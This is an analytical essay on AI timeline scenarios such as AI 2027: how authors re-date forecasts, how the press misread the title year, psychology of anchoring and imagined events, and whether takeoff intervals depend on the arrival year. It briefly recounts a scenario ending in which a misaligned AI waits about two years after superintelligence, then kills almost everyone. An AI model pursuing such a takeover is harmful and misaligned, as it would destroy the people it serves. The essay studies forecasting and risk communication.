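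The re-dating formula makes the defence more tempting, because it gives a new date whatever happens. Suppose AI progress stopped completely at the point the story reaches in month 6. The pace measured so far would then fall every month. Twelve months after publication it would be 6/12, or 0.5, and the formula would move an event from month 21 to month 42. After 24 months the pace would be 0.25 and the event would move to month 84. The predicted date would get three and a half months later for every month that passed, yet the author could keep describing the scenario as slow but on track.

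A revision is easier to trust if the author explained beforehand how it would work. For a dated scenario, a usable rule would fix four things at publication:

- which measures the author will grade, how to average them and on what dates;
- how the result will change the remaining dates;
- what result would lead the author to withdraw the scenario instead of re-dating it, such as a pace below 0.4 at two reviews in a row or major events in the wrong order;
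- that the original dates will stay beside the new ones.

The third part distinguishes an update from an excuse. In the stalled example, the author would have reached a threshold of 0.4 after 15 months. The rule must also apply when events happen sooner than the scenario predicted. The experts Tetlock studied found reasons they had almost been right far more readily than reasons they had almost been wrong.

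*AI 2027* passes part of this test. Its team has moved its forecasts in both directions and left the old dates on its website. In February 2026 the team also explained how it grades the story and adjusts the forecast, but only when it published the first results. It then changed the set of measures before the second grading, and it has never said what pace of events would make it abandon the story. The team allows that events may be "veering off in a different direction entirely", but doesn't say how anyone would recognise this.

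Ryan Greenblatt's checkpoints for Redwood Research come closer to a rule. He wrote months in advance how much he would raise his probability if Anthropic met the June 2026 checkpoint, so readers could hold him to the new number.

Lifland's history of his own forecasts shows why such a record matters. He cut his median from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, and to 2035 by the middle of 2024. He later wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he made either change, though he suggested likely reasons, such as faster progress than he had expected. Few forecasters admit this, and nothing suggests the revisions were unreasonable, but nobody can now check whether the evidence justified a shift of 15 years.

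Re-dating a scenario does not change how accurate the original forecast was. If superhuman AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance has a squared error of 0.25, and one who gave it 20% has a squared error of 0.04. New dates published in 2026 change neither score and should be scored separately. Keeping the scores separate matters for a scenario whose authors said they were risking being wrong so that people could judge years later who had been right.

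The team's forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which gives the team another possible excuse if they turn out wrong. The condition makes sense, because the group wants governments and companies to slow down and shouldn't have to count success as a forecasting error. But it also resembles another defence on Tetlock's list, that the conditions for the prediction were never met. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and one company has paused training for two months, the group and its critics could disagree about whether the forecast had failed. They could settle this now by agreeing on how long a pause, at how many companies, would void the forecast.

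### What ages in a scenario without dates

An author who counts from a milestone never has to move a date, but other details still become outdated. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind it. That gap isn't tied to a calendar date, but by early 2026 the AI Futures Project thought the real lead among the top American companies was more like 0 to 2 months. One reader doubted that any company was in the lead, since each was ahead in different areas.

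That detail would matter just as much in a story set in "the year of the automated coder". A company nine months ahead of its American rivals can spend half a year on safety and stay in front, but a company only two months ahead can't, so a plot in which the leader voluntarily slows down becomes harder to believe. If the author invents a name for the company, a bankruptcy or merger won't make the scenario wrong, but a change in the industry's structure still can.

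Technical assumptions also go out of date. In many stories about AI, a company finishes training a model and then discovers what it can do. Companies now update their models so often that "finishes training" is "a bit of a misnomer", as *AI 2027* predicted it would be. The AI Futures Project thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably all continuations of one original model. An author who used the end of training as the starting milestone would have trouble saying when it happened. The same reader had expected, from his understanding of the story, that a company would keep its best coding model to itself for at least four months. He guessed that by early 2026 the public was waiting only about one month. A plot that depends on a long period of secret progress would need to explain why companies had gone back to keeping their models secret for longer.

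The longer the milestone takes to arrive, the less the starting conditions will resemble those the author had in mind. Dario Amodei based his figure of "millions of copies" of powerful AI on the expected size of computing clusters in about 2027. If available computing power doubled every year and powerful AI arrived in 2032, it could run 32 times as many copies, provided each needed the same amount of computing. Institutions would be different too. An author writing in 2024 could assume that no outsider would see inside an AI company before takeoff. By November 2026, according to Mother Jones, Anthropic had said it was giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers.

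These changes are all harder to notice than a missed date. When 2027 ends, readers of *AI 2027* will know to check what happened. A reader who finds an undated scenario in 2032 has only its publication date as a warning, and has to work out which of its assumptions still hold. The pace formula doesn't help with that. It can move a takeoff from 2027 to 2029, but it can't correct a nine-month lead to two months or predict what the leading company would then do.

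## Do readers take the date for the forecast?

The title of *AI 2027* gave Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI, and a footnote gave his median, which was a later year. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues explained the difference in the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". Two months later, newspapers reported that an AI expert had pushed back his date for the destruction of humanity.

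### The headlines of January 2026

After the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model at the end of December, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the Guardian ran almost the same headline. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a revised "doom timeline". Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went further, claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

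The AI Futures Project replied by listing mistakes in the reports. Some implied that the team had been confident about 2027, though it had said from the start that it couldn't predict a specific year. Several compared the team's old most likely year with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median, which is a different kind of figure. Several also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though they came from Eli Lifland's inputs.

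The size of the delay depends heavily on which figures a journalist compares:

| Comparison | Before | After | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the story, against the new model with Lifland's inputs | December 2027 | 2034 | More than 6 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 or 2 years |

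The first comparison mixes two people's views and two kinds of estimate. The Independent reported "about a three-year" delay and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, after telling readers that the old date was 2027. A reader who subtracted one date from the other would have got a delay of seven years.

The articles did include some of the necessary caveats. The Irish Examiner mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected it to take longer. Both newspapers quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines already ran past 2027 when it published. The AI Futures Project accepted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or new most likely years very prominently, and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's figures first. But a change from one year to another is easy to put in a headline, and the title had supplied the first year.

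Both newspapers showed a more serious confusion about the end of the story when they pointed out that the new forecast gave no date for AI destroying humanity, as though the old one had. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors hadn't thought much about exactly when that would happen. They had the AI wait about two years after becoming superintelligent because it would lose little by waiting and could use the time to make sure it could survive without people. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and he thought many of his co-authors had been close to 50%.

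The team had therefore spent months on the year of takeoff and much less time on the year of extinction, but both appear in the story as dated chapters. Readers can't tell from a chapter heading how much work went into its date. Authors could mark which dates come from a forecast and which only serve the plot.

### What the title did

The size of the response to *AI 2027* was at about the 90th percentile of what Lifland had expected. He told AXRP that many people focused on the timing of AGI more than the team had anticipated, partly because of the title. He was pleased that many readers had come to believe AGI "could happen quickly", but some fixed on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median forecast. He was also disappointed that so few people had responded with good scenarios of their own.

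This is an author's impression of his own readers, and he mostly hears from people who cared enough to respond. Other evidence is thin but suggests that readers took away different things. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. According to the Irish Examiner, Vance appeared to refer to it in May 2025 when he discussed the AI arms race with China. That arms race is part of the plot and doesn't depend on the year. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience and a critic of claims about AI, called the scenario a "work of fiction".

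The dispute over the title came later, mostly on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had shaken his head when he saw it. He thought Kokotajlo's team was giving up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, at the expense of people who had been more cooperative. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't think it would make any difference.

Kokotajlo replied that it probably would have. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project. Kokotajlo had argued for a while that the scenario should be called "What Superintelligence Looks Like". His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 story, but colleagues persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the year. The alternative he came to prefer would still have shown readers the date, because its proposed web address was superintelligence2027.com. Another commenter noticed that it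 also fit the content poorly, since the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like.

A different critic worried that if the predicted disaster hadn't happened by 2028, people might dismiss AI safety as they had dismissed the 2012 apocalypse by 2013. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern and said the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer or taken the time to move the story to a later year. He was considering a stronger disclaimer for the supporting forecasts. The critic thought disclaimers wouldn't help, because the scenario's footnotes, graphs and long appendices made it look precise anyway.

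The team's own estimates support the critics. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the team's views, there was about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly than in the story, so the embarrassment Yudkowsky predicted was the more likely outcome when the team chose the title.

Defenders of the title argued that no alternative would have attracted as much attention, and that the attention was worth some inaccuracy if readers understood the dangers and found the order of events believable. They also argued that someone who really thinks AGI could arrive that soon should be honest and say so loudly, so that others can prepare and everyone can see the mistake if it doesn't happen.

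A third defender thought the title would hardly matter, reasoning that if AI has clearly stopped being a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the year against the team, and if it hasn't, "AI 2029" would have looked just as foolish. But Kokotajlo also considered it quite likely that 2027 would end without that change being clear and that AGI would arrive in 2029 or 2030. "AI 2029" would then have looked far-sighted, while many people would have stopped listening to the team behind "AI 2027" a year or two too early.

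Other readers accepted the original title but wanted the team to change it when the forecasts moved. One suggested an announcement as short as "nearly unchanged: 2028 not 2027". A team member replied that they were worried about the problem too, but renaming the scenario seemed like a lot to do just to repeat what they had said from the start. He added that they might have to do it anyway. They were also working on a blog post about their timelines and on an "AI 2032".

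If the team had renamed the scenario "AI 2030" in January 2026, the new title would have looked too late by November, when the team's forecasts had moved earlier again. Any year in the title will often be out of date, and the only alternative is to leave the year out.

### Toby Ord's alternative

Ord's essay for Forethought, published in March 2026, covers how to communicate forecasts as well as how to make them. Ord thinks most people take a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope they will take it as a median. By that standard, even a perfect forecaster would look wrong half the time, because half of her median dates should pass without the event.

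Ord expected some of these complaints to come in 2027, because the scenario was widely known and many news outlets had reported it as a precise prediction. The loss of trust could spread from the team to everyone who works on the dangers of AI. He therefore advised people who take long timelines seriously to avoid claims that would discredit them if AGI came late.

To show what a single year leaves out, Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms. The forecast gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later terms. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would be ready in about one case in three. Ord's own forecast, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100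 years away.

Ord argued that some disputes about AGI come from people describing different parts of the same forecast. One person points out that the world could change completely within a few years, and another replies that it will more likely take 10 or 20. Ord believes both claims. A scenario set in 2027 illustrates the first, and readers misunderstand it if they take it to deny the second.

Broad forecasts can be misused too. Ord feared that government ministers who heard about the uncertainty would choose whichever date suited them, since the experts couldn't rule it out. He compared them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A vivid story about an early date may prevent this mistake better than a graph, though Ord didn't make that argument.

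In the comments on Forethought's essay, one reader asked how to explain AGI timelines to friends. He had told people that he didn't know but that AGI could well arrive between 2030 and 2040, and they seemed to find this uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040, which gives a rough likelihood for each date. Someone else proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, since American schoolchildren and their parents already use such ranges for university admission scores. The first reader thought that three numbers would confuse more than nine in ten of the people he knew.

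The same reader asked why the story wasn't called "AI 2031" and felt it was a little disingenuous to choose the most likely year. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors disagreed. He thought a scenario could use the most likely year if its authors were open about it and the year fell between roughly their 15th and 85th percentiles. In hindsight, he thought it would also have been reasonable to push for a date between his own forecast and Kokotajlo's. He said the team hadn't explicitly considered how well the date would spread. With forecasts this wide, his rule would permit almost any year over several decades. It therefore depends mainly on authors explaining their choice of year, and the January headlines showed that little of such an explanation gets repeated outside the original document.

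Experienced readers can make the same mistake as journalists. A commenter on Forethought's essay had often heard people trained in careful reasoning talk as though the median were the whole estimate. Ord's own message was also simplified in the announcement of his July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. The announcement's list of topics includes "The case for 'broad timelines'", followed immediately by "Transformative AI is likely a decade away".

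### How a number affects an estimate

Psychologists have studied several effects that could explain why a year in a title stays in readers' minds. The best known is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they saw earlier. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

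*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014), which tested 6,344 participants in 36 groups, repeated four later anchoring experiments. In one, participants estimated the height of Mount Everest after being told either that it was higher than 2,000 feet or that it was lower than 45,500 feet. The anchors strongly affected the estimates in all four.

An anchor can shift people's estimates even when it is absurd. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked some people whether Gandhi was older or younger than 9 when he died, and others whether he was older or younger than 140. The first group's average estimate of his age at death was about 50, and the second group's was about 67. So a reader who considers AGI in 2027 ridiculous might still give an earlier date than she would have before hearing the title.

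But all these experiments made people think about the anchor just before they answered, and someone who merely sees the words "AI 2027" may not do that. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich tested this weaker exposure in *Incidental Environmental Anchors* (2008). Their participants expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. David Shanks and colleagues looked for such effects again in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (2020) and found little sign of them. Anchoring therefore better explains the effect on people who consider whether AGI will arrive by 2027 than the effect on people who only glance at the title.

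A scenario's year also differs from a number on a wheel because it contains information. If a well-informed forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year, a reader with no firm view of her own should move her estimate towards it. Suppose she expected AGI in 2060 and now expects it in 2045. This change alone doesn't show whether she learned something or was anchored. To find out, an experimenter would have to give some readers the same story with a randomly chosen year and tell them it was random.

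### How a story affects a probability

Scenario writers also ask readers to picture events, which can make the events seem more likely. John Carroll tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who had imagined Ford winning did. Carroll found a similar effect when he asked people to imagine a good or bad season for a college football team.

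Imagining can also change what people do. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter described the benefits of cable television to one group of householders and asked another group to imagine enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

Adding detail to a scenario can make people think it more likely, even when it should make them think it less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations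 in the same year. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes it. Yet the second group, which had been given a reason for the break, put the chance at 0.47% on average, compared with 0.14% for the first group (both are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers).

A scenario does something similar, since the details that make the complete story less probable can also make it more convincing. A reader who doubts that AI will automate research by August 2027 may find it easier to believe after reading the story that leads up to it, with its company, stolen model and alarmed officials.

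Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, asked students to imagine having an invented illness. Imagining familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, made students think they were more likely to catch it, while imagining symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, made it seem less likely. Some readers may likewise struggle to picture an AI wiping out humanity with a biological weapon, and may end up more sceptical than before. Marcus, who compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller, was not persuaded by its detail.

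One remedy is to have people imagine more than one outcome. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote a second ending partly because it feared that a single one would make it look more confident than it was. But AI automates coding in early 2027 in both endings, so the second one protects readers from overconfidence about the outcome but not about the date. To do that, the team would have had to publish a story with later dates alongside the first. Romeo Dean's story set in the 2030s came out afterwards and got less publicity.

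### Dates, delays and the way a question is put

A calendar date can also change how much people care about an event. Economists say people discount something when they value it less because it lies in the future. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* (2005), Daniel Read, Shane Frederick and colleagues asked people to compare sums of money they would receive at different times. They gave the later time either as a date, such as 17 October, or as the equivalent delay, such as six months. People discounted the later sum markedly less when they saw a date.

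Suppose someone would accept $100 today in place of $120 "in twelve months". Her discount rate is 20% a year. If she is instead given the date of the later payment, still a year away, and would accept $100 today in place of only $110, her rate is 10%. She minds the same wait less when she sees the date.

Robyn LeBoeuf found the same pattern in *Discount Rates for Time Versus Dates* (2006). She concluded that people pay more attention to the length of a wait when they are given that length than when they are given only the end date.

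Applied to AI, this suggests that "AGI in 2031" could move people to prepare more than "AGI in five years" would, which would help authors who want governments to act early. However, the experiments dealt mostly with money that participants could expect to receive, and a possible catastrophe is neither certain nor a reward. The experiments also compared two descriptions of the same moment, whereas a milestone-indexed date such as "two years after automated coding" has no fixed distance from today. The date/delay effect is therefore evidence about whether to write "2031" or "in five years", and only indirectly about whether to leave the year out.

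Surveys of AI researchers provide more directly relevant evidence. In 2016, Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, surveyed machine learning researchers about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. She asked some of them how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance of such AI, and asked others how likely it was to exist after a set number of years.

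Grace reported in *Some survey results!* (2017) that researchers' forecasts differed between two forms of a question that should give matching answers. Researchers asked when a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached gave a median of 40 years, while others asked for the chance of reaching it within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. Fixing the year consistently led to later forecasts, both for this milestone and for most questions about particular tasks and jobs.

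The wording of the milestone mattered even more in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though doing every task would seem to cover every occupation. If specialists' forecasts change this much with the question, general readers probably don't have a firm date for "AGI" that a scenario could confirm or overturn.

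These surveys and the anchoring experiments suggest different effects. A scenario with a year in its title prompts readers to ask, "Will this really happen by 2027?" Grace's results suggest that people asked about a fixed date in this way will be relatively sceptical, while the anchoring experiments suggest that their own estimates will move towards 2027. Both could happen to the same reader, who might firmly reject 2027 and still name an earlier year than she would have before reading the scenario.

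None of these experiments used a story about AI, so they can't establish how large either effect would be for AI scenarios. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same scenario with calendar years, with only the time since the starting milestone, or with no times at all. Everyone would then give their own probabilities for several years and estimate the probability the author gave to the stated year. The second answer would measure the confusion behind the January headlines. A fourth group would read the dated version with a sentence at the top stating the author's probability. If that group estimated the author's probability correctly, authors could keep their dates and move the footnote into the first line.

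### Whether leaving out the year helps

If an essay gives no date, headline writers can't take one from it, but readers may look for one elsewhere. In his 2024 essay, Dario Amodei left open when powerful AI would arrive. In January 2025 he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a month later he added that it would almost certainly come by 2030. Ord's essay quotes both statements and presents Amodei as one of the best-known supporters of very short timelines. Readers of the 2024 essay can now easily attach those years to it.

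Readers do the same to authors who try harder to avoid dates. Yudkowsky has long told people to stop trading timelines, which he compared to astrological signs, and maintained that he himself didn't know. In the discussion about the title, another commenter disputed this, citing a bet Yudkowsky had made about 2030 and a remark about children who might not live to see kindergarten. From these, the commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could destroy humanity. The commenter thought the forecast would have been respectable if Yudkowsky had stated it, but because he hadn't, the two were left arguing about what he had predicted.

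When an author gives no dates anywhere, readers rely on their own expectations. Suppose a scenario has governments lose control eighteen months after AI automates coding. A reader who expects automated coding in 2028 will worry about 2029 or 2030. One who expects it in 2045 will worry about 2046 or 2047, if at all. Both may think the author agrees with them.

An undated scenario is therefore less likely to change anyone's mind about timing, in either direction. That is a drawback for an author who wants to warn people that AGI could come soon, but an advantage for one who has nothing useful to say about when it will come. An undated scenario can still include intervals such as "eighteen months". Readers can take these for firm forecasts, just as they did with 2027, though the author may have been equally unsure of them.

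Readers don't always take the year in a title as a prediction. Axios accurately described *AI 2040: Plan A* as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and that short phrase was enough to explain the year. For *AI 2027*, the equivalent phrase would have been something like "the most likely single year, though it will probably take longer", which is accurate but sounds contradictory to anyone who doesn't know the difference between a mode and a median.

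## Do the intervals after a milestone stay the same whatever year it arrives?

If an author writes that governments lose control "eighteen months after AI automates coding" and leaves the year open, eighteen months has to be about right whatever year that happens, whether 2028 or 2045. In the notation t_k = M + d_k, the author assumes that the interval d_k is independent of the arrival date M, so knowing when the milestone arrived would not help you predict how long the next event will take. The author can still be very unsure of the interval, as long as the range of possible lengths is the same for every arrival year.

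The intervals may not stay the same, for two reasons. First, a world that reaches the milestone in 2045 will have different chips, laws and governments from one that reaches it earlier, and these can change how long the later steps take. Second, the date is evidence of how hard AI research is. If AI takes until 2045 to automate coding, the research has probably turned out harder than people expected, and the later steps may be harder too.

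Even a moderate correlation matters if the milestone arrives many years late. In the earlier example, the author expected the milestone in 2032 and a later event two years after it, using bell curves with standard deviations of 4 years for the date and 1 year for the interval. If the date and the interval have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent, each year of delay adds 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125 years, or a month and a half, to the expected interval. If the milestone arrives in 2040, eight years late, the author should expect the later event after three years instead of two.

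### How forecasters estimate an interval

For *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without any help from AI. They then estimated how many times faster AI would make the research, and let this speed-up grow along the way. If people alone would need H years, and the speed-up rises geometrically from a to b as the work proceeds, the step takes

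H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

years. Suppose people would need three years and the speed-up rises from 5 to 25. The step then takes 3 × 0.16/1.61 ≈ 0.3 years, or about 3.6 months. If computing power grows more slowly and people would therefore need 4.5 years, the step takes about 5.4 months. Anything that adds half to the human-only time also adds half to the interval.

The same formula comes close to the forecast's own medians:

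| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The simulated median for the first step was a little shorter, about 3.6 months, because Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder could already do the rest of the research. Each step would take people about five times as long as the one before, but the steps get shorter because the speed-up grows by an even larger factor.

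Both inputs are largely guesses. To get the four years, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might lack. It might need only new training exercises, which people could build in about two years. It might instead need a scientific advance, or exercises that use much more computing power, and they guessed that either would take about five years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. The first, multiplying a list of gains, gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The second started with AI workers who are 30 times as fast as people but have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. Using informal polls, they guessed that this shortage would cut the workers' pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, which leaves a speed-up of about 7. Further adjustments, mainly for the workers' greater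 numbers and skill, raised it to 26. The third method used interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies and gave 24.

The forecast uses 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the last two methods agreed so well, but both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for skill, which came from a survey of eight of their friends in the industry. If that factor is wrong, both results are wrong in the same direction. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected slower progress, with a combined median of a little over six months for the first step and a year for the second.

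Some critics think such large speed-ups are impossible. They argue that if a task takes up 10% of researchers' time and AI can't make it any faster, research as a whole can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI could also choose better experiments, so researchers would learn more from each slow one. This reply works only if AI becomes much better than people at choosing experiments, which the AI Futures Project tries to estimate in its newer model. On AXRP, Lifland said that hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments.

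### Where the date enters the calculation

The formula contains no year, but the estimates that go into it depend on the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027 and reasoned that most obstacles to automating all AI research in that year would also have prevented a superhuman coder. Its early arrival was therefore evidence that no large obstacle remained. If the coder arrives in 2035 instead, the argument is much weaker, because whatever delayed it for eight years may also delay automation of the rest of AI research.

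The date also matters because research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. In the forecast, AI improves by a fixed factor each time the total research effort in history doubles. How long a doubling takes depends on how fast effort has been growing. If effort has doubled every year, the total so far equals two years of work at the latest pace (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2), so doubling it at that pace would take two years. This would be true in both 2027 and 2040 if the growth continued. But if effort then stays level for five years, the total rises to seven years of work at the current pace, and doubling it takes another seven years.

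An interval can therefore stay the same at any date if computing power and the research workforce keep growing at a constant rate. Forecasters don't expect this, and Lifland told AXRP that growth in both would slow a lot in the 2030s. When the AI Futures Project allowed for slower growth in its revised dates for *AI 2027*, takeoff started later and lasted about two years, compared with a year and a half if the timeline were stretched uniformly. The project noted that its model leaves out AI's help in designing chips, which would shorten takeoff.

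### Whether takeoff has to wait for more chips

The effect of slower growth depends on whether AI can keep improving itself with the chips it already has. Forecasters summarise this with a number, r. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, AI's research becomes 2^r times as productive. The next doubling requires twice as much effort, but AI supplies that effort 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

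Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for r was 4, which means each doubling takes an eighth as long as the last. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of takeoff, estimated r at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. At 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and at 1.2 it takes 87% as long. Ege Erdil and his co-author Barnett argued that r is probably near or below 1, because research depends on experiments and data as well as thought. At 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

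The disagreement comes partly from how people measure progress. Davidson mainly looked at how much less computing power newer methods need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this undercounts advances that older methods could not have produced with any amount of computing power. They agreed that r would fall as AI approached the limits of what is possible.

If r stays well above 1, takeoff could be over in months, before anyone could finish a new chip factory, and the year would have little effect on its length. If r drops below 1 early on, further progress has to wait for more chips. In some runs of the AI Futures Project's newer model, AI goes from automating all research to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades until companies have more computing power. Nobody yet knows which case applies, so the length of takeoff may depend on its date.

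Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years. His estimate was higher than the model's 43% largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusted the model's estimate of takeoff speed less than its estimate of when takeoff would start.

### Davidson's wider measure

Davidson started from an earlier milestone. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes his 2023 model, in which takeoff runs from AI that can automate 20% of jobs to AI that can automate all of them. AI "can automate" a job if it is clever enough in principle, even if a company would still have to adapt it to the job or, for plumbing, give it a robot body. Davidson himself counted cognitive tasks across the world economy rather than jobs.

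The choice matters because people still do most of the work when this interval starts. The number of researchers, the money companies can raise and the supply of chips therefore affect more of the interval than they would if it started after AI had automated coding.

Davidson's odds also show how one assumption can affect both the arrival date and the interval. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his median estimate for training AGI with 2020 methods was 10³⁶ calculations. If it took only about 10³¹, he would give a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, 70% less than three years and 90% less than ten. That is a much faster takeoff than he forecast. A lower requirement also brings AGI closer, because companies need less time to build enough computing power, so early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in this model.

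According to the AI Futures Project, the model originally put AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected. With newer data, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The same inputs determine how fast AI gets from 20% to 100% of tasks, so anyone who adopts the new start date has to recalculate the interval too. By 2025, Davidson thought there was a 50% chance that AI would make three years' worth of ordinary progress in one year once it fully automated its own research.

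Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares worlds in which AI automates all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It gives two reasons to expect slower takeoff in the later worlds. The first is that AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or helping to make more of them. Improving software is the fastest of these and probably the first that AI will take over, so a late takeoff is more likely to depend on the slower ones. The second is that if each improvement in AI is hard and expensive, both the wait before takeoff and the takeoff itself will be long.

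A late takeoff could instead be faster, because companies that have spent fifteen more years building data centres will have far more chips on which to run the first AI able to do research. Forethought's second reason would still apply, though, because it concerns the difficulty of the problem rather than the supply of chips.

### Growth, construction, elections and laws

Some events keep to their own schedule whatever AI can do. When an interval includes one of them, its length depends on the year.

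Computing power is the most important case. If a step needs ten times as much computing power, and the supply quadruples every year, the step takes about 1.7 years. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China's production of AI chips doubles each year in the early 2030s, and Western production grows 1.6-fold. At those rates, production would take 3.3 years to grow tenfold in China and 4.9 years in the West. The same step can therefore take two to three times as long once growth has slowed.

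Construction limits how quickly anyone can respond. In the story, gas turbine makers plan two to three years ahead and keep underestimating how much electricity AI will need. A nine-month takeoff starting in March 2027 would have to run almost entirely on turbines ordered by 2025, while a five-year takeoff could use power plants that nobody had planned when it began.

Elections come at fixed times. If takeoff begins at a random point in the four-year American cycle, a nine-month takeoff has a 19% chance (9/48) of including a presidential election, and a two-year takeoff has a 50% chance. A ten-year takeoff would include at least two. Laws and treaties can have fixed dates too. Suppose two countries have agreed to inspect each other's data centres until the end of 2036. The inspections could last throughout a two-year takeoff that begins in 2030, but if it begins in 2035, the agreement will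 run out before takeoff ends.

The number of people ready to deal with the dangers also depends on the year. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on risks from AI, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community would grow two- to sixfold. Governments would also have had more years before a later takeoff to learn about AI and use it in their own work, so they might respond within weeks to a warning that would have taken them months to act on in 2027.

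### Takeoff in 2027 and in 2033

The takeoffs in *AI 2027* and *A 2032 Takeoff Story* begin almost six years apart. Romeo Dean worked on both scenarios, so their agreement isn't independent evidence, but comparing them shows which details one author thought would change with the year.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast branch | *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow branch |
|---|---|---|---|
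| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | January 2033 | January 2033 |
| AI automates all AI research | 5 months later | About 1 month later | Nearly 2 years later |
| Superintelligence | 9 months after the coder | About 8 months after the coder | More than 2 years after the coder |

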